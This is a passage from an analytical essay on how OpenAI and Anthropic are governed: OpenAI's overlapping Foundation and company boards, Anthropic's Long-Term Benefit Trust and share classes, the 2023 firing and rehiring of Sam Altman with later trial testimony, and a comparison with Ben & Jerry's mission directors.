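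Under the rule, directors can't consider the shareholders' interest in the money, but they can probably still consider how the money would serve the mission. OpenAI believes that it needs enormous revenue to pursue that mission. A director could therefore argue that losing $5 billion would leave the company with less compute, let a less careful rival get ahead and so harm humanity. To reject this argument, the other directors would have to judge how much the mission needs the revenue, and a court would be reluctant to second-guess them. The rule still has some value, since a director who wants an early release has to explain how it would benefit the public, and colleagues who disagree can't be accused of neglecting the shareholders.

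It also applies only to safety and security. Not For Private Gain criticizes it for not explicitly covering other decisions in which profit may conflict with the mission, such as lobbying. If OpenAI considered campaigning against a safety law that would reduce its sales, its directors could probably balance shareholders' interests against the mission as usual.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

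All of the Foundation's 11 directors except Kolter and Christiano also sit on the company's board. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and ensures that the mission and commercial success advance together. One reasonable argument for the overlap is that directors who attend the company's meetings know far more about the business than a separate charity board would, and are less likely to make a drastic decision based on poor information.

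But the power to remove directors is a weak check if the people who hold it would have to remove themselves. Transformer wrote in 2025 that the Foundation's directors largely deferred to Altman, who sits on both boards. Not For Private Gain argues that if most of these directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Class N shares will chiefly protect them from large investors such as Microsoft. It cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover by Musk. Preventing a hostile takeover may well serve the mission, but it doesn't restrain the company's own management.

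On safety issues, the overlap between the two boards does less legal harm than critics suggest, because directors have to put the mission first in both roles. On other matters, such as pricing and contracts, the same people balance profit and purpose as company directors but owe their loyalty to the mission as Foundation directors. They therefore have a reason to treat a difficult question as ordinary business, where they have more freedom. The annual training that the attorneys general require on these duties may help directors recognize a conflict, but they still have to resolve it themselves.

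Some directors have commercial interests too. Not For Private Gain counted six with ties to OpenAI or its market, all on the company's nine-member board. Altman has invested in OpenAI's partners and suppliers. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers. The other two, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run the digital bank Nubank and the bank BNY, which both use OpenAI's products. They joined both boards in July 2026, and *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connected their appointment with a possible stock market listing in 2027.

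Some of these ties are more worrying than others. A bank that uses ChatGPT can switch to a competitor, and its chief executive gains little from a reckless release. An investor in data centers or chips has a more direct interest in how much compute OpenAI buys. The *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page published about a year after the recapitalization, points to a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chip maker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally owned shares in Cerebras. This doesn't prove that the contract was bad for OpenAI or that any of them influenced it improperly. But D'Angelo was listed as a member of the safety committee only weeks before the signing, and that committee needs members who don't gain from larger chip orders.

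### The Foundation's wealth and its grants

The Foundation has by far the largest financial interest in OpenAI of anyone on the public's side. Taylor counts this as a strength, and OpenAI adds that ordinary shares align the Foundation's incentives with "impact and growth". The best version of this argument is that the Foundation's shares lose value both if it blocks a safe and useful model and if it permits a release that ends in a disaster.

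That works for disasters that ruin OpenAI, but much less well for harm that falls mostly on other people. If someone used OpenAI's models in a cyberattack that nobody could trace, for example, the share price might hardly move. At the autumn 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion, the Foundation's stake of about 22% is worth roughly $275 billion. A decision that lowered the share price by a tenth would cost the Foundation about $27 billion on paper, more than the $25 billion it has committed to its first programs.

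Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the Foundation's warrant makes this worse, because its target of a tenfold rise in the share price over 15 years could lead the Foundation to favor speed. This concern seems somewhat overstated. The target requires demanding growth of nearly 17% a year, but what matters is the price at the end of the 15 years. A delay of a few months in 2026 should hardly affect that price unless OpenAI permanently loses customers as a result. The warrant gives the Foundation a stronger reason to oppose lasting limits on the company's growth than to hurry any one release.

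The Foundation's grants are easier for the public to see than its oversight. Taylor announced the $25 billion commitment in October 2025 without a timetable. Part of it is for health, including open collections of medical data and funding for scientists. The rest is for "AI resilience", which he compared to the cybersecurity industry that developed to protect banks, hospitals and power grids. The Foundation has since added work on jobs and supporting communities. In March 2026 it made its first full-time hires and said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. By September it still had no chief executive.

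At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would need 25 years to spend the $25 billion. Taylor presented the recapitalization as a "direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", and Altman said in August 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is even roughly right, most of the money will arrive too late for its stated purpose. A new foundation can reasonably start slowly to avoid wasting money on careless grants, and its spending may well speed up.

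Faster grants would not make the Foundation better at controlling the company, however. Choosing good medical research takes different skills from deciding whether a model is safe to release. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May that the for-profit company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may sound worse than he intended. But it is consistent with the Foundation's hiring, which has been for grants and general operations.

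The Foundation could change this quickly. The memorandum entitles it to any company employees and technology it reasonably needs for its mission, without charge, and the Foundation's board settles disputes about what is reasonable. A committee that wanted 20 engineers to examine the company's tests would have a strong claim to them. Hiring some from outside would be better still, since company employees may hesitate to criticize the managers they will later return to. The memorandum does not mention committee staff, however, so the *OpenAI Report Card* goes too far when it claims that the memorandum requires a properly staffed safety committee.

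### If the company wanted to buy unsafe compute

If OpenAI wanted to sign a $100 billion contract for computing power and the Foundation believed the resulting models would be too dangerous to build, the company's board would still decide. The Foundation must approve certain actions, including sales of material assets, but not purchases of compute, however large. Under the old structure, the nonprofit's board could have refused the contract directly.

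The Foundation could argue that the purchase is a safety issue, in which case the company's directors would have to consider only the mission and the committee might have a veto. Whether the argument would succeed depends on the unpublished contract between the Foundation and the company. It is plausible because the committee oversees model development, and compute largely determines which models a lab can develop. But OpenAI would sign years before the models existed, so the committee would have no test results to examine. The company could reply that it was only reserving capacity, which it might use to serve customers, and that the committee could judge each model later.

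If that argument failed, the Foundation could replace the company's directors before they signed. The overlap between the boards makes this unlikely. If every director votes the same way on both boards, the Foundation can oppose a purchase that the company approves only if the nine shared directors split five to four in favor and both Kolter and Christiano side with the four. The Foundation's board would then oppose the purchase by six votes to five, and the same six could replace the five on the company's board. Each additional director who served only on the Foundation's board would make its judgment more independent.

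Once OpenAI has signed a contract for computing power, new directors can't simply cancel it. The committee could still stop OpenAI from releasing a model trained on the new chips, but the payments would continue, and OpenAI would have less revenue to make them with. Large purchases therefore make later vetoes more expensive without changing the committee's legal powers. The attorneys general could have added compute commitments above a certain size to the list of actions that need the Foundation's approval. The company would have objected that this would slow negotiations with suppliers, but a contract that lasts for years can usually wait a few weeks for a second board. The Foundation could still ask for this rule, since it appoints the directors who would have to agree to it.

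## Giving control to a trust and the founders: Anthropic

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every OpenAI director, but Anthropic divides that power between two groups. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) chooses a majority of the board. Since the listing in November 2026, Anthropic's seven founders have chosen the rest, and they can outvote all other shareholders on most other matters.

### How the trust works

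Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, when it completed its Series C funding. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company wanted its directors to have the right incentives at a few key moments when its decisions would affect people far beyond Anthropic.

An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, who can sue trustees for neglecting their interests. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which serves a goal and has no beneficiaries, so others must be able to enforce its rules. The company can, as can groups of shareholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, listed this enforcement power among its concerns. The risk to the trustees is probably small, since a lawsuit should succeed only if they have broken the trust's rules. But the public, whom the trust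 is supposed to protect, cannot enforce it.

The trust's main power is to elect directors. At first it could elect one of Anthropic's five, and that number was to grow to three. Under an early version of the company's charter, the trust would be able to elect the third in May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The board later grew to seven seats, with four for the trust to fill. Directors chosen by the trust became a majority on April 14, 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Amazon and Google alone had invested about $11 billion by early 2025, so the trust may have been entitled to a majority well before then.

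That majority lasted about a month. Jay Kreps, who held one of the trust's seats, resigned in May, and the seat was still empty when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the board on October 7. Three of the six remaining directors held trust seats: Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and the former White House official Chris Liddell. The other three were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided any vote that split the trust's directors from the other three. The trust could have prevented this by filling its empty seat.

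Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic adds that they do this "in consultation with Anthropic", so the company has some influence over who will oversee it. Four of the five seats had members in late October:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and is the only original trustee who remains.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
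- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July, as Anthropic (2026) announced.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October.

The fifth seat had been empty since August. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that its last occupant, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. A trustee who may later want a job at Anthropic has a reason not to annoy its managers, even without owning shares, though there is no sign that Cuéllar favored the company while he was a trustee. Requiring former trustees to wait a few years before joining the company would remove much of that incentive.

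The trust also has a right to advance notice of certain actions. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. An earlier charter gave the trustees only five days to respond to such a share sale, which is very little time for part-time trustees to judge a buyer or replace a director.

The trust can block important decisions, as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, says, but only indirectly. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. They can advise the company's leaders and choose and remove directors, but they cannot directly stop a release, as OpenAI's safety committee can.

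### The five classes of shares

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus created five classes of shares. Two of them consist of a single share.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | What it earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | General matters, with one vote per share and at most 49.9% of the total | A full share of profits |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | Nothing |
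| F | A company that the founders own (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the total | Nothing |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | The same as Class A |
| T | The trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | Nothing |

Only Class A shares trade on the stock market. Anthropic sold 956 million new ones in the initial offering, and existing shareholders sold another 24 million (Anthropic, 2026). The company set aside up to a fifth of the offering for individual investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). Anthropic warned all buyers in the prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

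Class N shares usually turn into Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unrelated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake, the buyers would gain votes that Amazon never had. This would reduce the other Class A holders' share of the vote, because the founders' 50.1% does not shrink when the number of Class A shares rises.

The founders needed a special share because they own so little of the company. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares, so each founder owns about 1.4% of it and all seven together own about 10%. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* cited an earlier estimate that Dario Amodei owned about 2%, one of the smallest stakes in decades for a founder taking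 a company public as chief executive.

The Founder LLC, the company that holds the Class F share, belongs to Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of the founders who remain members decides how the share votes. If they cannot agree, its votes split in the same proportion as those of the Class A shares. This would be the only case in which public shareholders decide a general vote. For example, if Class A holders favored a proposal by 60% to 40%, the founders' 50.1% would also split 60–40, and the proposal would pass with 60% of the total. Seven founders cannot tie on a yes-or-no question unless one abstains, but if one leaves, the remaining six could split three to three.

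The Class F share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. This prevents a single founder from holding all its power for long, but two founders could still do so, because two make a majority when three members are left. Those two could be the Amodei siblings. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in the controlling vote.

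According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the board will divide into three groups of directors with three-year terms after the share lapses. Public shareholders will therefore not be able to replace at once all the directors they elect. Because the Class T share has no expiry date and no other single holder will be able to dominate the remaining votes, the trust should become more powerful as the founders leave.

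### Counting the votes

In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who at Anthropic can refuse commercial pressure when it conflicts with the mission, and the answer depends on which decision is being made.

The trust fills four of the seven seats on Anthropic's full board without a vote by other shareholders. The founders cast 50.1% of the votes for the other three seats, so they can elect their candidates without anyone else's support. Four founders are enough to decide how those votes are cast. Before the listing, investors could fill Razavi's seat, but now they can't be sure of electing anyone.

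The founders' influence over the board may also extend beyond their three seats. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee a listed company's board nominations. It exempts "controlled companies", in which one holder can elect most of the board, and the independent trust's power to do so qualifies Anthropic. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, on its nominations and governance committee.

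Suppose a group of impatient shareholders proposes that Anthropic release every finished model within a month. If the founders oppose the proposal, the Class F share lets them defeat it by at least 50.1% to 49.9%. They can defeat any other proposal in the same way, including one from shareholders who are worried about safety and want the company to publish more about its safety tests.

Anthropic could normally stop being a public benefit corporation (PBC) only if the trust's four directors and the founders both agreed, because the directors could refuse to propose the change and the founders could vote it down. Splitting the power protects the mission best here, because neither group could make the change alone.

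The board would decide a dispute about a compute contract. If the founders' three directors wanted to sign another $100 billion of commitments and the trust's four considered the resulting models too dangerous, the contract would fail by four votes to three. With one of the trust's seats empty, the vote would be three to three. The trustees, but not the founders, can dismiss the trust's directors, so they could replace one who seemed too willing to defer to management. They are better placed to do this than the directors of the OpenAI Foundation, most of whom would have to overrule or remove themselves. However, the trust's directors owe their legal duties to Anthropic rather than to the trust, and each may sincerely conclude that the contract is worth the risk.

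To defeat the trust itself, the founders would have to change its powers or end it.

### The kill switch

A kill switch lets a large majority of shareholders remove the mission guardians or end their powers. Anthropic included one from the start because the trust was so novel that its designers wanted a way to correct mistakes. Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders or, until the trust gained its board majority, with the directors. A supermajority of shareholders could also act without the trustees' consent, and the designers called this third way "a kind of failsafe".

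The Financial Times has reported that this supermajority was 85%. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis from the website AI Lab Watch, quotes an older version of Anthropic's charter with the same figure. That version required 85% of the voting power of all shares entitled to vote generally, excluding the trust's shares and non-voting shares. Alternatively, it allowed separate votes by several groups of shareholders. Three-quarters of the directors also had to approve any change to the trust's rights in the charter, so four trust directors on a board of seven could have blocked such a change.

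An 85% threshold gives a veto to anyone who controls more than 15% of the votes. If a quarter of Anthropic's shares had no vote, the founders' 10% of the company would have given them about 13% of the votes. With a few allies among employees or early investors, they could have protected the trust from the other shareholders, but they would have needed the support of most outside investors to abolish it.

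The charter did not contain the whole mechanism. loops found nothing in the September 2026 version that let shareholders override the trust without its consent, and concluded that this power must be in the trust agreement. Anthropic had kept that agreement private for three years, and the Effective Altruism Forum post criticized the company for not showing that the trust could "actually do anything that stockholders don't like". On October 26, Anthropic published the trust agreement and the founders' agreement with its prospectus (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

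The listing also changed who matters in such a vote. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders hold the Class F share, and employees hold Class E shares, which vote on a few specified protections. If he is right, the two groups no longer need outside investors to end the trust.

The 85% figure predates the Class F share, so it is not a reliable guide to the current rule. If it still applied and the Class F share counted toward it, the founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the 49.9 points held by Class A shares. Outside shareholders could not reach 85% without the founders. The founders need allies under either rule, but they would probably find it easier to persuade their own employees than shareholders with 70% of the Class A votes.

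Making employees the deciding group has some advantages. Many employees join Anthropic because of its mission, and they would notice if the founders tried to remove the trust to release something dangerous. They also know far more about the company's models than most shareholders. But their pay depends partly on Anthropic's share price, and they may be personally loyal to the founders. Rijo adds that employees lose their Class E shares if they join a competitor, so some who leave over a disagreement will lose their vote.

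The trust would therefore be most vulnerable when it tried to do something drastic. If it replaced directors to dismiss a popular founder or stop a profitable model, the founders and employees would be the most likely to object, and together they might have enough votes to end the trust.

### The founders' stakes and promises

At the offer price of $83, each founder's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion, so the founders have a large personal interest in decisions they also greatly influence. The prospectus calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true, since they left OpenAI partly over safety and set up the trust when they could have kept its powers for themselves. But most founders believe they are the right people to run their companies, and the Class F share leaves public shareholders no way to act if they disagree.

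The arrangement is less extreme than Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta, because Anthropic's founders have to agree among themselves and elect only three of the seven directors. Investors have also become used to giving founders extra votes. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of the companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. The founders of the most promising companies can probably demand extra votes, so the votes may not have caused the higher returns. The returns also don't measure how well founders protect the public.

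Each of Anthropic's founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. A founder who did so would keep about 48 million shares, worth $4 billion at the offer price. The pledge is some evidence that the founders are not working mainly to get rich, but it does not remove their interest in growth. Keeping $4 billion is still enough to influence most people's judgment, and someone who plans to give away $16 billion may want that sum to be larger and may believe it will save many lives.

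Founders can also give shares away without losing their votes. Rijo reports that two charities have signed irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote their shares. These votes hardly matter while the founders agree and have 50.1% of the total, but they would matter more in a deadlock, when the Class A vote decides, or after the Class F share lapses.

In October the company itself also announced that it would put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. The fund received 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price. According to Kahn, the fund will donate to charities and may directly support people whom AI has harmed, such as workers who lose their jobs to automation. Bilanz adds that Anthropic may use the fund to support its mission in other ways, which could cover many kinds of spending.

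The fund is much smaller than the OpenAI Foundation's stake of roughly $275 billion, but it avoids the conflict the Foundation faces when a safety decision would lower the value of its shares. Anthropic's trustees have power over the board but own no shares, and the fund's shares carry no votes, so a trustee can support an expensive delay without making any charity they oversee poorer. But apart from their reputations, the trustees have less to lose than the founders if they neglect the job.

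### Whether the trustees know enough about AI

Anthropic describes the trust as a body with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The current trustees cover the last three fairly well, but none made their career in AI safety. Paul Christiano, who did, was one of the five original trustees, but he left in 2024 and now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. Mowshowitz writes that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

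Anthropic's defenders can reply that the trustees' main task is to choose good directors and notice when the company is neglecting its purpose, which does not require them to evaluate models. People who have run large institutions may do this better than researchers. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, when he had to decide quickly, with poor information and under intense political pressure. Daniela Amodei said that Stubbs had followed the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". Trustees who are not AI researchers are also less likely to depend on Anthropic for jobs, funding or friendships, and the company already employs many safety specialists who can advise them.

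These are good arguments for having some trustees from other fields, but weak arguments for having no specialist. Advice from Anthropic's staff is least useful when the staff share the company's mistake, and a trustee without technical knowledge may not know which questions to ask. The trustees also advise management on AI's risks, which is harder without knowing the research. If a director claimed that a dangerous result was only a flaw in the test, an expert trustee could check the claim, while the others would have to decide whom to believe.

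The board does not clearly make up for this. Reuters reported in October that the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan has valuable experience running a drug company, whose products need extensive safety testing before they reach the public. But drug trials have established methods and an outside regulator that can refuse approval, and AI companies have little of either.

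Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* ends with about two pages of commentary from the trust. Anthropic plans to publish the report annually, which is more than Delaware law requires. The trustees could use their commentary to report how often they have objected to a decision and how the company responded, which would be better evidence of their independence than their credentials are. They could answer the criticism of their expertise more directly by giving the fifth seat on the trust to an AI safety researcher who does not work for a lab.

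## Testing whether mission guardians can use their power

OpenAI's nonprofit directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and took him back five days later. This is the clearest example of what can happen when a lab's mission guardians use their full legal power against its management. Anthropic's trustees have not yet had a public fight with their company's management.

### Five days in November

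The nonprofit's board then controlled OpenAI's for-profit company directly. Its directors chose their own successors. Fried and Reiter (2026) write in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that the directors appear to have had no duty except to the mission. Three of the six worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley of the RAND Corporation; and Adam D'Angelo.

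At noon on Friday, November 17, the board told Altman on a video call that it was removing him as chief executive and as a director. Brockman, who was not on the call, resigned in protest the same day. The other four directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for them to do their job, but they gave no examples.

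Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the decision minutes before the public did. It reaffirmed the partnership that day but privately pressed for Altman's return, as did the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, other investors and OpenAI's senior managers. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director replied that destroying the company "could be consistent with the board's mission". The reply was legally defensible, but it was a terrible thing to tell people whose jobs depended on the company.

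On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, and told employees that dismissing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Microsoft then announced that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would join it to lead a new AI research team. On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The signatories included Murati and Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

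On Wednesday the board gave in and reinstated Altman as chief executive. Every director except D'Angelo agreed to leave, and two new directors joined D'Angelo. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings but later gave it up because of antitrust concerns. Altman returned to the board in March 2024. Sutskever and Murati left OpenAI later that year, and each started a company.

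### What people said under oath

Most of the main participants described these events at the spring 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The jury ruled against Musk on May 18, but his complaint was that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit purpose, so the verdict does not settle whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

The testimony makes the board's reasons look stronger than its 2023 statement did. According to Robertson and Lopatto's (2026) live trial coverage, Toner said that Sutskever had first come to her with serious concerns, and that the directors acted on a "pattern of behavior" rather than any single event. She had learned about ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, which didn't surprise her because she was used to the board knowing little. Sutskever had been weighing his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies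 About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported McCauley's testimony that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could believe Altman.

Murati gave the most specific example. She said in a recorded deposition that Altman had once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Part-time directors depend on the chief executive for most of what they know about a company. If the chief executive misinforms even senior colleagues about safety reviews, the directors can't oversee safety, whatever powers the charter gives them. The board's complaint about candor was therefore also about safety, though hardly anyone could have understood this from its announcement.

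SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Altman denied having created a "toxic culture of lying" and testified that he believed he was honest and trustworthy. Musk's lawyer listed four former colleagues who had said under oath that Altman lied to or misled them, and Altman disagreed with all of them. None of the four is neutral, since Sutskever and Murati now run competitors, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats when Altman returned. But Murati had signed the letter demanding his return, so she wasn't simply defending the side she took in 2023.

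The trial also showed how badly the board failed to persuade its own staff. McCauley said the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". The board had offered almost no account of its own to counter this simple story. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he couldn't get clear answers from the directors either, and called the episode "amateur city". According to Courthouse News, he offered to hire Altman and Brockman partly to stop them from founding a new AI company or working for Google or Musk.

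According to California Insider, Nadella also said he had wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees". His offer instead weakened the board's control by giving those employees somewhere else to work. It also protected Microsoft, which would get Altman and much of the staff if the board held out, or keep its partner if the board gave in.

Altman had said on a podcast that came up at the trial that the directors had the legal power to dismiss him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", California Insider reports. He called this "its own kind of governance failure". When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, he added that the old board had rehired him and appointed the new one. That is formally correct, but the directors cast those votes because they thought they had no other way to save the company.

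### Why legal control was not enough

One of Hart and Zingales's remedies for amoral drift is to move power from shareholders to the board. OpenAI had done this about as thoroughly as a company can, but its board still lost. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests this happened because limiting shareholders' power doesn't limit the power of superstakeholders, the employees and suppliers who own a large share of future profits and provide something the company can't do without. Superstakeholders can stop the work if they dislike a decision, while shareholders can sell their shares or perhaps sue.

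OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which they had had few chances to sell. In November 2023, they were waiting for a sale to investors led by Thrive. It closed in February 2024 at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion in the previous year's sale. During the November crisis, investors began to pull out of such purchases and considered valuing the equity at zero. Many employees therefore stood to lose most of their wealth just before they could sell some of it.

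Microsoft supplied nearly all of OpenAI's compute. That June, Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. Microsoft did not have to threaten a cutoff, because OpenAI's staff could have continued much the same work as employees of Microsoft, which had the data centers and a license to OpenAI's technology.

These two kinds of pressure reinforced each other. Threatening to resign is normally risky, but Microsoft's job offer removed most of the risk. As more people signed the letter, anyone who stayed could expect to own part of a company that could no longer build models, so each signature gave the remaining employees more reason to sign. By the time nine in ten had signed, the board could not keep its decision without losing the company.

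The chapter presents its account of the employees' motives as speculation. Some were probably loyal to Altman, and others may have distrusted a drastic decision that nobody would explain. Moving to Microsoft would have made their OpenAI equity nearly worthless, so employees who cared only about money would have hated to carry out their threat to leave.

Sutskever's behavior fits the financial explanation especially poorly. In 2026 he estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026), or about 0.8% of the company at its March valuation of $852 billion. The same fraction would have been worth roughly $650 million at the $80 billion price, yet he voted to dismiss Altman. He testified that he had raised his concerns because he feared OpenAI could be "destroyed" (Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*). He changed sides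 once the dismissal itself threatened to destroy OpenAI, which suggests that attachment to an organization can undermine its guardians as easily as greed can.

If money was the stronger motive, a lab could change how it pays people. The chapter suggests giving employees more shares when the company meets its safety goals, with an outside body such as Anthropic's trust judging whether it has. But safety is hard to measure, and a model's worst consequences might appear long after a typical three-year award has paid out. A lab could instead pay staff and suppliers in cash. It could raise the cash through bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals, or through cheap loans that convert into shares if it abandons its mission. According to the chapter, too few investors would probably fund either. This objection is much stronger for labs that have committed hundreds of billions of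 dollars to compute.

If loyalty and distrust mattered more, the guardians' best remedy is to explain themselves early and in detail, which is far cheaper. A stock market listing also helps a little, because employees no longer depend on a private sale that a crisis could cancel. But employees of a listed company can see their wealth fall within minutes of the guardians' decision.

### Guardians who do too much

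The usual criticism of mission guardians, also made in the chapter, is that they will yield to commercial pressure and do too little. Fried and Reiter think guardians can also do too much. Investors can't replace them, and no incentive ties the guardians' interests to achieving the mission. The guardians may therefore take a stand that both hurts investors and defeats the guardians' purpose, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". They find only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with self-appointed guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.

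When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, independent directors received nine of the 11 seats on the ice cream maker's board. They were responsible for the company's social mission and could block uses of the trademark that they reasonably judged harmful to the brand. Unilever controlled finances and operations and chose the chief executive. The arrangement lasted two decades without an open conflict. The directors claim that in 2008 they persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Vermont, which, if true, was a success for the mission.

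In 2020 the board, led by Anuradha Mittal, told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. Israeli law forbids companies from refusing customers because of where they live, so ending those sales probably meant leaving Israel altogether. On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli partner's license when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had not agreed to this and told NBC so.

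| Date | What followed |
| --- | --- |
| July 2021 | Unilever loses almost $10 billion of market value |
| 2021–2022 | At least six US states order their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, including $111 million of shares held by New York's fund |
| June 2022 | Unilever gives the Israeli partner permanent rights to the business |
| July 2022 | The independent directors sue Unilever, and the two sides settle in December |
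| September 2022 | Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announces his retirement |
| November 2024 | The directors sue again, alleging that Unilever broke the settlement |
| June 2025 | Unilever stops funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had received about $5 million a year |
| December 2025 | Unilever completes the spinoff of its ice cream business, and new term limits remove Mittal and two other directors |
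| January 2026 | The remaining independent directors resign rather than sign the new owner's code of conduct |

Gioino gives a much larger loss, $20 billion to $26 billion, over the months after the announcement. The license dispute can't explain all of either figure. Unilever published disappointing results in the same week, and the news story that Fried and Reiter cite for the July fall attributed it to rising commodity prices. The Reuters headline they cite linked Jope's departure to the arrival of an activist investor and to a "GSK debacle", Unilever's failed attempt to buy part of the drug company. The dispute certainly damaged Unilever, but probably by much less than these totals.

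The directors failed in their main aim, since the partner they had tried to drop now owns the Israeli business. But in the 2022 settlement they won Unilever's promise of $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups and, after an amendment, $2 million a year to Palestinian almond farmers for at least ten years. The second lawsuit was partly about whether Unilever had kept those promises.

The Ben & Jerry's case also supports a different lesson from the one Fried and Reiter draw. The directors could announce a boycott but not carry it out, because Unilever controlled the chief executive, the website, the money and the foreign trademarks. OpenAI's directors had far broader legal powers, but they depended on employees Microsoft could hire and servers it could withdraw. In both cases the guardians tried to do more than they could enforce. The remedy could be to give guardians less authority,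 as Fried and Reiter prefer, or more of the practical resources they need to use it.

### Hershey and Novo Nordisk

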